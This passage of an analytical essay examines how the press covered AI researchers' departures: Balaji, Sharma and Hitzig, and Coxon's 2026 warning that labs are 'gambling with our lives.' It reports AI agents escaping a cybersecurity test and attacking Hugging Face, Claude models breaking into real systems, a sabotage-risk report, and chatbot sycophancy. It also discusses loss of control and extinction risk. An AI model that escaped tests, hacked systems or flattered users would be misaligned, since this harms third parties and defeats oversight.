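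Musk was also suing Altman and OpenAI over the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, and Balaji's parents attended some of the proceedings. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, though he said he would appeal (Lat, 2026, *Judicial Notice (05.25.26)*). Musk's rivalry with Altman is a reason to give his opinion little weight, but it does not refute the allegation, which has to be judged on the physical evidence.

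People who believe the allegation usually think Balaji knew something dangerous to OpenAI. "So Suchir knew something," Ramarao told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David. The New York Times's lawyers had named him as someone who might hold relevant documents about a week before police found him, and the timing made the theory more persuasive. However, he had already published his argument, and Hulbert thought the newspaper would have used his testimony mainly "for color". He may have had documents that outsiders never saw, but that possibility is not evidence that anyone killed him.

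### What happened to the copyright story

In October 2024, coverage of Balaji was about copyright. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* is typical, and Dupré, in *Fair Misuse*, already described him as "blowing the whistle". Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Balaji's claim alongside a safety researcher's resignation, which may have encouraged readers to see the two men as part of the same protest.

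From December most headlines were about the death. Legal Dive was an exception, since it reported the suicide ruling and then explained that Balaji had analysed the four fair-use factors. No published count of the articles seems to exist, but the longer ones give some idea of the balance. Garfinkle and Schwartz's profile includes a few paragraphs on two lawyers' opinions of his essay, but most of it concerns his life, his death and his mother's campaign. Silverman's feature reports that Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law, but it never mentions fair use and doesn't explain why he thought so or include OpenAI's reply.

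Some later accounts also changed his message. Sampath (2025), in *What Really Happened to Suchir Balaji?*, wrote that Balaji had spent his last months warning the world about "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Ramarao told Carlson that her son considered unregulated AI "a harm to humanity". These accounts have some basis, because he had told the New York Times that he expected OpenAI to do society more harm than good. But the harm he described in detail was to writers, programmers and websites. KTVU also wrongly reported that he still worked at OpenAI when he died, though he had left three months earlier.

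### Suspicion, fear and easy dismissal

The episode gave people who distrust AI companies a far more serious accusation than restrictive contracts or neglected safety teams. Silverman sees real public disgust with the technology industry behind the online rumours. But a murder allegation without good evidence makes it easier for a company to present its critics as cranks, including those who can prove their claims.

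Ramarao told a vigil in December 2024 that her son's upbringing in ethics had led to his death, and asked whether there was any protection for whistleblowers. An employee who believed her would have a reason to stay silent. One who accepted the official finding might still be put off by seeing strangers argue over Balaji's phone calls and state of mind. No one seems to have surveyed lab staff about whether the case deterred them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

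There is better evidence of fear among people who talked about Balaji. Most of the acquaintances Garfinkle and Schwartz interviewed asked for anonymity because of the conspiracy theories. An intellectual property lawyer who said that Balaji's essay "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways" also asked for anonymity for this reason. The lawyer's unwillingness to be named made it harder for the public to judge whether Balaji's legal argument was right.

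Daren Firestone, a lawyer who works with whistleblowers, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he advises clients to stay anonymous and use official channels, partly because publicity brings pressure. Mary Inman, another whistleblower lawyer, co-founded Psst.org, where employees can deposit information in a digital lockbox. If several people from the same company do so, the service can put them in touch so that nobody has to come forward alone. Silverman argues that pressures such as intimidation, legal threats and lack of money have stopped more would-be whistleblowers than hired killers have.

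Silverman thought people were more likely to remember Balaji as "a right-wing meme" than as a catalyst for reform. Balaji's parents now say they will also campaign in Washington for whistleblower protection and AI governance. Members of Congress could support both causes without believing that Balaji was murdered.

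## Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig: a vague letter and a specific essay, February 2026

Two AI researchers left their jobs on Monday 9 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, posted a farewell letter on X that day. It was so general that reporters disagreed about what he objected to. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, explained her departure in a guest essay about advertising in ChatGPT, which the New York Times published that Wednesday. She named a policy, explained how she expected it to go wrong and proposed three alternatives.

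### What Sharma wrote

*A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) printed the main text of Sharma's letter to his colleagues. He thanked them for their kindness and integrity and said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He had also developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He was especially proud of some "internal transparency mechanisms" and of a final project on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity".

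Sharma then gave his reasons for leaving. "The world is in peril," he wrote, from a series of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and bioweapons. He thought humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its power. He also wrote that people often struggle to act on their values. He had noticed this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where he said staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

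That last remark is the letter's only criticism of the company. Sharma did not name the values, say where the pressure came from or identify any decision it had changed. He asked nothing of Anthropic or any government. He said he did not know what would come next, but wanted to work with integrity and explore questions that felt essential to him. He hoped to "explore a poetry degree" and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". The letter closes with a poem by William Stafford about following a thread through life.

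### The headlines and Anthropic's answer

Some outlets led with the poetry. Agarwal (2026), in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, presented Sharma's tentative hope of pursuing poetry as his reason for leaving, and Elliott, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, described him as an "AI safety boss" who had quit "to write poetry". Others led with the warning, as in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Both details are in the letter, but leading with the poetry suggests an eccentric career change, while leading with the warning suggests alarm about AI.

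Several writers made fun of Sharma. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked his four footnotes, the poem and a Zen quotation, and suggested that he should have let ChatGPT write the letter. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* traced one footnote to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", a philosophy that seeks a new shared story for humanity, and recounted sexual-assault accusations against one of the book's main authors. People may learn something about Sharma's judgement from what he reads, but nothing about how Anthropic makes decisions.

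Other criticism was fairer. Gizmodo asked whether Sharma would share what he had seen inside the company, and Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found the text "painfully devoid of specifics". The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It* answered Sharma's line about values with "Water is wet." The tone is hostile, but employees of almost any organisation could say they find it hard to live up to their values, so Sharma's line gives outsiders little reason to think worse of Anthropic in particular.

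PC Gamer also joked that perhaps Sharma's "stocks just vested". Landymore wrote that public resignations often advertise the person leaving or a new company, but he admitted that poetry did not fit this pattern. The poetry, which attracted the most ridicule, is therefore decent evidence against a commercial motive.

An X user quoted by PC Gamer called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and listed Leike, Kokotajlo and Sutskever among its contributors. Those three had left OpenAI with very different messages, and Sutskever's was not a warning. Readers who see these letters as one genre may stop looking for new information in them.

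Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's research, and that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. This usefully corrected labels such as "safety lead" and "AI safety boss", but the statement, as CNN reported it, did not address the pressures he described. Anthropic could easily leave them out because Sharma had mentioned no event for it to explain.

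### How readers filled the gaps

South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described Sharma's letter as "emotionally specific but institutionally non-specific", which allowed people to read their existing opinions into it. Some reporters added details it did not contain. Semafor wrote that Sharma had said "the safety team" faced constant pressure, although he was writing about the whole organisation. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* listed sycophancy among the crises that led him to quit, but he had mentioned it as a subject he was glad to have studied.

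The Decoder thought Sharma was suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. That is a possible interpretation, but he never compared the company with what it had been before. Segre's Catalan column *Un comiat poètic* was sympathetic and defended his turn to poetry as consistent with the Stafford poem. Even so, it credited the letter with warnings about confirmation bias and declining mental abilities that are not in it.

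On 10 February, the day after Sharma posted his letter, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage systems or decisions in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. The timing led some people to connect the two. South First found no evidence that the report was a response to Sharma, and Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched an earlier model.

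The company's documents were more useful to an investigator than Sharma's letter. Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". In an update published with the report, it concluded that the model had not crossed an important capability threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A reporter could ask who makes those judgements and what evidence would change them. After reading Sharma's line about pressure, a reporter would mainly have to ask what he meant, and according to flyingpenguin he declined to comment to Forbes.

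### Colleagues and confidentiality

The vagueness has two charitable explanations. First, Sharma may have been writing for people who already knew the details. His post, which Northeast Herald reproduced, introduced the text as "the letter I shared with my colleagues", and they would presumably have known which transparency mechanisms he meant, and perhaps which pressures. Second, the letter was a farewell, where thanks and a favourite poem are natural. But Sharma chose to publish it, and he could have added a paragraph explaining the details to outside readers.

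Other people have been specific when writing for colleagues. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly but had accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) traces how Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all to considering it desirable to push progress forward.

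Confidentiality is the other possible explanation. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, said that the agreements he had signed influenced which experiences he shared. Sharma probably had similar obligations, which would explain why he described no incidents or test results. They do less to explain why he gave no clear opinion. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it was dropping its non-disparagement terms, and Leike had shown that a departing employee could accuse a company of neglecting safety without revealing secrets.

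Sharma may not have wanted to accuse anyone. South First wrote that the letter read more like a "moral resignation" than a whistleblower's document, and its gratitude and attention to his own failings are most naturally read that way. His critics were right that he gave no evidence against Anthropic, but he had not clearly claimed to have any.

His research was a better lead for reporters. A few weeks earlier, Sharma and his co-authors had published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Hawley lists some of the patterns they found. Claude had sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on absent people, and written entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Other researchers could examine the study's methods and ask how common these conversations were. Agarwal and Hawley both described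 the study, while PC Gamer mentioned it in half a sentence.

### Hitzig's case against OpenAI's advertising plans

Hitzig's essay carried the headline "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), and DT Next, an Indian news site, reprinted the text. OpenAI had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. Hitzig wrote that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She worried that advertising based on those conversations might manipulate people in ways that nobody knew how to understand or prevent. She did not consider advertising immoral, and she accepted that AI was expensive to run.

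OpenAI had promised to label the ads clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because advertising income would give the company strong reasons to override them. She cited Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later ended the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had promoted as giving users more control had made private information public.

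Hitzig suspected that OpenAI's principles were already eroding. The company had ruled out increasing engagement solely to earn more from advertising. Yet the press had reported that it was trying to raise the number of daily users, and she thought it was probably doing so by making ChatGPT more flattering. This part of her argument is weak, because a company can seek more daily users to sell subscriptions, which would not break a rule about advertising. She also relied on press reports, and her essay contains almost no inside information despite her two years at OpenAI.

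Hitzig's central claim is a forecast, but people can test much of it by watching what OpenAI does. Any user can see whether the ads stay labeled and at the bottom of answers. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether advertisers influence the answers, though they could run experiments or ask OpenAI for access to its systems.

Hitzig also rejected the idea that the only alternative to advertising was AI for the rich. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the most expensive subscriptions to it and its main rivals cost $200 to $250 a month. She proposed three ways to keep access broad:

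- Businesses that use AI for valuable work that employees once did, such as writing property listings, could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else. American telecoms companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but accept binding oversight. A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversational data the company could use for targeting and what it had to tell users.
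- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

Each proposal has practical difficulties. The government makes all telecoms carriers contribute to the fund, but an AI company that introduced a surcharge alone might lose customers to a cheaper rival. Hitzig cited Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content moderation, as a partial precedent for binding oversight, but she acknowledged that critics doubt the board's effectiveness. Case-by-case consent may work for medical research but be too slow for advertising to hundreds of millions of people. Because Hitzig had offered a plan, which Sharma had not, she could answer these objections or use them to improve it.

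OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNN asked for comment. Altman had defended the ads a week earlier, after Anthropic mocked them in a Super Bowl commercial. Global News reports that he accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and argued that advertising would keep ChatGPT available to people who did not pay. Hitzig had accepted that benefit in her essay. Altman's argument did not address her main objection, that the company would break its own rules once it depended on advertising money.

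### Whether specific criticism gets a better hearing

| | Sharma | Hitzig |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | X, after he had sent the letter to colleagues | The New York Times |
| Tone | Grateful, personal and literary | Critical, but open to advertising under strict conditions |
| Criticism of the employer | Staff face pressure to set aside what matters most | Advertising income will lead OpenAI to break its own rules |
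| What outsiders could check | His published research | The ads, OpenAI's stated principles and Facebook's record |
| What he or she wanted changed | Nothing specific | How OpenAI pays for free access and controls users' data |

Reporters who wrote about Hitzig alone generally represented her well. SiliconANGLE explained that she objected to OpenAI's direction, not to ads as such. The Decoder put her main argument in its headline, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Neither article ridiculed her, so in this comparison reporters treated the specific essay more accurately and respectfully than the vague letter.

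Hitzig's choice of outlet probably helped. A New York Times essay has been edited and carries some of the newspaper's authority. Advertising is also a familiar subject, and the example of Facebook let readers judge her argument without knowing anything about AI. Sharma's poem and footnotes would have invited jokes even if his letter had included a detailed complaint.

Outsiders cannot directly compare how many people read Hitzig and Sharma, because X displays view counts for posts but the New York Times does not normally publish readership figures for individual essays. Sharma's "world is in peril" was easier to use in headlines because it was short and needed no explanation. Jacob Coxon's resignation post that September reached a very large audience, although a Fortune (2026) journalist criticised it as vague and without proof.

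Hitzig's essay was specific, but OpenAI did not answer it promptly either. The company had backed down on its exit contracts in 2024, when former employees had the documents and changing the contracts cost little. Hitzig had no leaked document, and she was asking OpenAI to accept limits on a new source of income.

### One story about many departures

Several outlets covered these resignations alongside other departures. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) recalled Hinton's 2023 exit from Google and covered Sharma, Hitzig, two co-founders who had just left Elon Musk's xAI, and Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired. Beiermeister had opposed a plan to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called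 the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

Covering the departures together gave readers context that a report on one person would lack. CNN pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. One resignation may have purely personal causes, but a common cause becomes more plausible if people at competing companies independently complain that commercial pressure is displacing other goals. Hitzig's complaint fits that explanation well, and Sharma's might.

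The xAI departures do not clearly belong in this story. CNN acknowledged that the co-founders' reasons for leaving were unclear, and Fortune (2026) noted that Musk had just merged xAI with SpaceX. Musk said a reorganisation had meant "parting ways with some people". Tech Brew (2026) described the co-founders' farewells as "amicable-sounding" but concluded that the week's exits pointed to "a bigger ethical problem". One of the two, Jimmy Ba, had predicted that 2026 would be the "most consequential" year for the future of the species. *One week in AI safety* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, presents his departure and his forecast of recursive self-improvement alongside Sharma's resignation as signs of trouble.

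Bundling the departures into one story also changed what people had said. The full headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* attributed Sharma's warning about a world in peril to researchers at both companies. CNN opened by reporting that an OpenAI researcher saw a potential for "the technology" to manipulate users, but Hitzig had written that about advertising built on users' private conversations. This made her sound like another person alarmed by AI in general, and CNN left out all three of her alternatives. Her precise wording did not prevent this, because a journalist who needs one theme for several people will tend to keep what they have in common.

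A list of dramatic exits also cannot show that departures are unusually frequent. If a hypothetical company had 3,000 employees and a tenth of them left each year, about six people would leave in an average week, and a reporter could usually find someone with a grievance. To show an exodus over safety, a reporter would have to count everyone who left, find out how many gave safety as a reason, and compare the result with earlier periods.

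The count would also have to include people who moved to safety jobs elsewhere. Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher, left Anthropic that same month to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Hawley reports that when Scandinaro announced the move, he warned that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Although he was joining a frontier lab, he stated the danger more clearly than Sharma's letter did.

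## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic: how the warning spread and who endorsed it

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, seven months after Sharma's farewell letter, another Anthropic researcher resigned on X. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote seven short posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He published no documents and described no misconduct. By Sunday morning his first post had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Several current employees of both companies had publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote, and that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed too.

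### The summer before the thread

Over the summer, frontier labs had disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic announced such incidents about a week apart, according to Huamani's Associated Press article *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in the week that Coxon resigned. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

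In July, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. Two years earlier, only one serving employee had put his name to the Right to Warn letter. Signing the new letter was safer because it contained no accusations against any employer and some of the bosses had signed it too. People could also sign without expecting AI to kill anyone, because they were requesting only the means to slow down.

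Both companies had paused some training while they investigated the break-ins. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

### What Coxon wrote, post by post

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns its basic abilities from enormous quantities of text, so he had helped build the capabilities he now feared. Many of the best-known researchers to leave with a public warning had instead worked on safety, according to The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of his interview with Time.

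In his first post, Coxon stated his job history and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." In the second, he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". He supported this prediction with progress that was already public and mentioned no unpublished results.

Coxon's third post contained the claims that made the news. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. These are factual claims, but he named nobody and described no particular conversation, so reporters had no specific statement to ask an executive about.

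Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe has some outside support. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. These results suggest that such fears are common among experts, but they don't confirm Coxon's claim, because the survey covered the research field in general and set no deadline as close as the end of the decade.

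His claim about private fear is harder to reconcile with his later argument. When Time asked him about a journalist who had accused him of "doomer posting", he replied that people only had to look at what the companies' chief executives had said publicly. Sam Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Executives may well be more frightened in private than they admit, but they had already acknowledged the risk in public.

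In the fourth post Coxon explained why people with these fears go on building AI. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. These are an insider's observations, and if he is right about OpenAI, his preceding claim that "the people building AI" earnestly fear extinction cannot apply to everyone there.

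The fifth post was about who should decide. Coxon called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). Someone who thought the chance of disaster was only 1 per cent could agree with him, because he objects to a few companies taking a risk on everyone else's behalf.

In his sixth post, Coxon said he thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US labs to pace development more realistic, but he doubted that they would prevent a global race. Preventing one, he wrote, might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Fortune complained in a headline that he had failed to say what people were supposed to do. Ordinary readers could reasonably feel that way, since they cannot carry out either proposal, but legislators and lab executives could. He told Time that the leading companies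 should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement.

In the last post, he asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He told Time that he had talked to many colleagues before leaving, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course was dangerous. He said they stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen anyway and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

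### Whether "whistleblower" fits

Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview with Coxon on Wednesday, reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his earlier interview with the Wall Street Journal, says he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses human abilities unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

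Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, but never called it fake. On that reading, a company can follow its own safety rules and still act irresponsibly by taking part in the race. But someone who saw only the first post in his thread, which said flatly that neither company was acting responsibly, would probably assume that he had witnessed something improper.

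The headline on Axios's interview with Coxon called him an "Anthropic whistleblower", although the article reported that he had seen no compromise on safety. The Los Angeles Times and the celebrity news site TMZ also used the word. Coxon rejects it in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, where he says he was only saying publicly what AI researchers discuss among themselves, not revealing company secrets.

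He is right about the legal meaning of "whistleblower", though newspapers use the word loosely enough to include him. The label still did him little good, because it leads people to expect evidence of wrongdoing. A critic can then call the lack of evidence a failure, even though Coxon had not promised any.

### From one exclusive to 169 million views

Coxon had almost no online presence before that Tuesday. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called the thread his first tweet. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, which paddo reports the newspaper published 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Three AI policy accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. According to the Hindustan Times profile, he decided to leave on his own, then asked for advice from friends and members of the AI safety community,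 who quickly spread his statements. Critics have since described this as a coordinated campaign.

The post spread fastest on the first night. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* reported 86 million views on Wednesday morning. Axios reported more than 115 million later that day, and Fortune reported more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon. Judging by paddo's total for Sunday, about half of the views in the first five days came before the first morning was over. Apart from the Journal's exclusive, Coxon's press interviews probably came too late to explain those early views. Huamani wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which overstates the audience, because X counts how often it displays a post and one person can see it several times.

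Coxon then spoke to Wired, Time, CBS News and CNN, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him that Wednesday. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, named the day of the thread "Coxon Day", and the Los Angeles Times used the name in the headline *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the scale of the response to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". When Wired asked Coxon why his warning had drawn attention when so many others had not, he said it was basically a matter of timing and mentioned the recent escapes from test environments.

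As the story moved from the technology press to television and celebrity news, the headlines became more definite. Coxon had written that AI builders believe their work *could* kill everyone by a certain date. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) promised readers "just how much time we have left", as though he had given a timetable. i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, a report on his CNN appearance, said he announced that the scenario "in which we all die" was coming soon. It also called him a safety researcher, although the Free Press Journal reports that he had moved to safety research only a week before resigning, after three years of making models more capable.

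### What his colleagues endorsed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his post in full. He began, "Jacob is correct here — we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

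Hubinger therefore confirmed the factual claim in Coxon's third post, at least for himself and some colleagues, but he did not endorse the rest. He thinks his employer is trying its best, so he would probably not agree that it is acting irresponsibly, and he said nothing there about a ban. His figure also covers "within the next decade", or until about 2036, whereas Coxon was writing about the end of this decade, three or four years away. A person could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction before 2030 very unlikely.

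Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)." He thought this could happen in the next few years, and said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks also confirmed Coxon's explanation that the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to Marks, researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg quotes a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

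At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, gave the highest number. The Free Press Journal reports that he put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If the report is accurate, his estimate assumes that nobody acts and can't be compared with estimates that allow for action. The newspaper may have misreported the condition, because it attached the same one to Hubinger's figure, and Hubinger's post contains no such condition.

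These replies are better evidence of what lab employees believe than Coxon's word alone, because the people who wrote them still worked at the labs, used their own names, and could expect their managers to read what they said. Axios' reporters also said they had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and had found them "increasingly spooked". But several volunteered replies don't show what most employees think, or whether Marks was right that concern rises with rank.

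The replies also add little independent evidence of the danger itself, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on related problems at the same company and have presumably heard the same arguments. But they know directly how well current alignment methods work, so their statement that no plan for superintelligence exists deserves more weight than their percentages. Other experts can challenge that statement by pointing to a method that would work.

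### How one employee's estimate became Anthropic's

Hubinger had said that his estimate was personal, and Marks had opened his thread by saying that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf. Most early reports respected this distinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified Hubinger as a current employee giving his own opinion, and TechSpot attributed the figure to a colleague of Coxon's. Stanciuc overstated Hubinger's position by calling him "a serving executive" when he leads a research team, but reminded readers that the number was one man's estimate.

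Some later coverage missed this distinction. In an October article about another resignation, Financial Express wrote that after Coxon left, "Anthropic later warned" of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. The figure and the timeframe are Hubinger's, and nothing suggests that the company adopted them.

The writer Cal Newport had gone further the day after the thread, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He quoted Hubinger and Marks accurately, then described them as "representatives" of the company who were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction. His headline attributed Hubinger's statement to Anthropic and called it a threat, although Hubinger had expressed a fear that harm would happen by accident, not an intention to cause it.

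Newport's argument was more careful than his headline. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safeguards that runs for days without supervision. He argues that such agents could do great damage without being superintelligent, and that the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. Someone could accept all of this and still reject Hubinger's estimate. Coxon and Hubinger would answer that the companies want long-running agents because these agents could automate AI research, so the companies could not stop building them without dropping out of the race.

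According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Both interpretations assume that the post was corporate communication. That mistake was easy to make because Hubinger used "we" for the belief and "I" for the number, in consecutive sentences, and his job title made him sound like a spokesman.

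If a company published an estimate, people could ask how it had reached the number, who had approved it and why it was still selling the product. An employee's estimate on social media shows only what he thinks. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", but that could include many disasters short of extinction. Combining his figure with Hubinger's would produce a company position that neither man had stated.

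Even when the number was correctly attributed, people interpreted it differently. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Outsiders compared it with the risks they accept from aircraft or medicines, which regulators can assess using accident records and trials. No such data exist for superintelligence, so the figure is much less precise than it looks, but that doesn't mean the true risk is small.

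### The companies' silence and Amodei's answer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied when the Associated Press first asked for comment. Anthropic later sent CBS a statement about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement did not address Coxon's concern. He thought the whole industry was moving too fast for anyone's safeguards, and had not said that Anthropic's were worse than other companies'.

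Altman did not address Coxon directly either. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that at a staff meeting that week he raised the possibility of slowing development of the most advanced AI, perhaps together with other labs, though he warned that some might not agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board on Wednesday. In a warning as grave as anything in Coxon's thread, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

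Amodei responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he raised two of Coxon's concerns, recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But in a passage of the essay quoted by paddo, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had written that a temporary halt to improving capabilities might be necessary.

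In paddo's view, Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite", but this exaggerates the gap. Coxon had also welcomed pacing agreements between US labs, and told Time that at minimum he wanted one on recursive self-improvement. Coxon and Amodei disagreed more deeply over who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies taking the risk at all, while Amodei proposed that Anthropic continue at a pace it set itself, with outside evaluators watching. How much Amodei's agreement with the diagnosis meant depends on what the evaluators could see and whether they could stop anything.

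Other executives were less supportive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

### Politicians in Washington and London

Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said on Wednesday that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited senators to a briefing the following week. In Britain, Lichtenberg reports, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

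Lichtenberg writes that no earlier warning had drawn such an immediate and bipartisan response. The response was certainly faster. Republicans and Democrats had also supported OpenAI's former employees in 2024, but over several months, and mostly on contracts and whistleblower protection. Now they were discussing extinction. Their statements still differed greatly in what they committed the speaker to. Sanders wanted to stop the technology, while Cruz expressed alarm without committing himself to any law.

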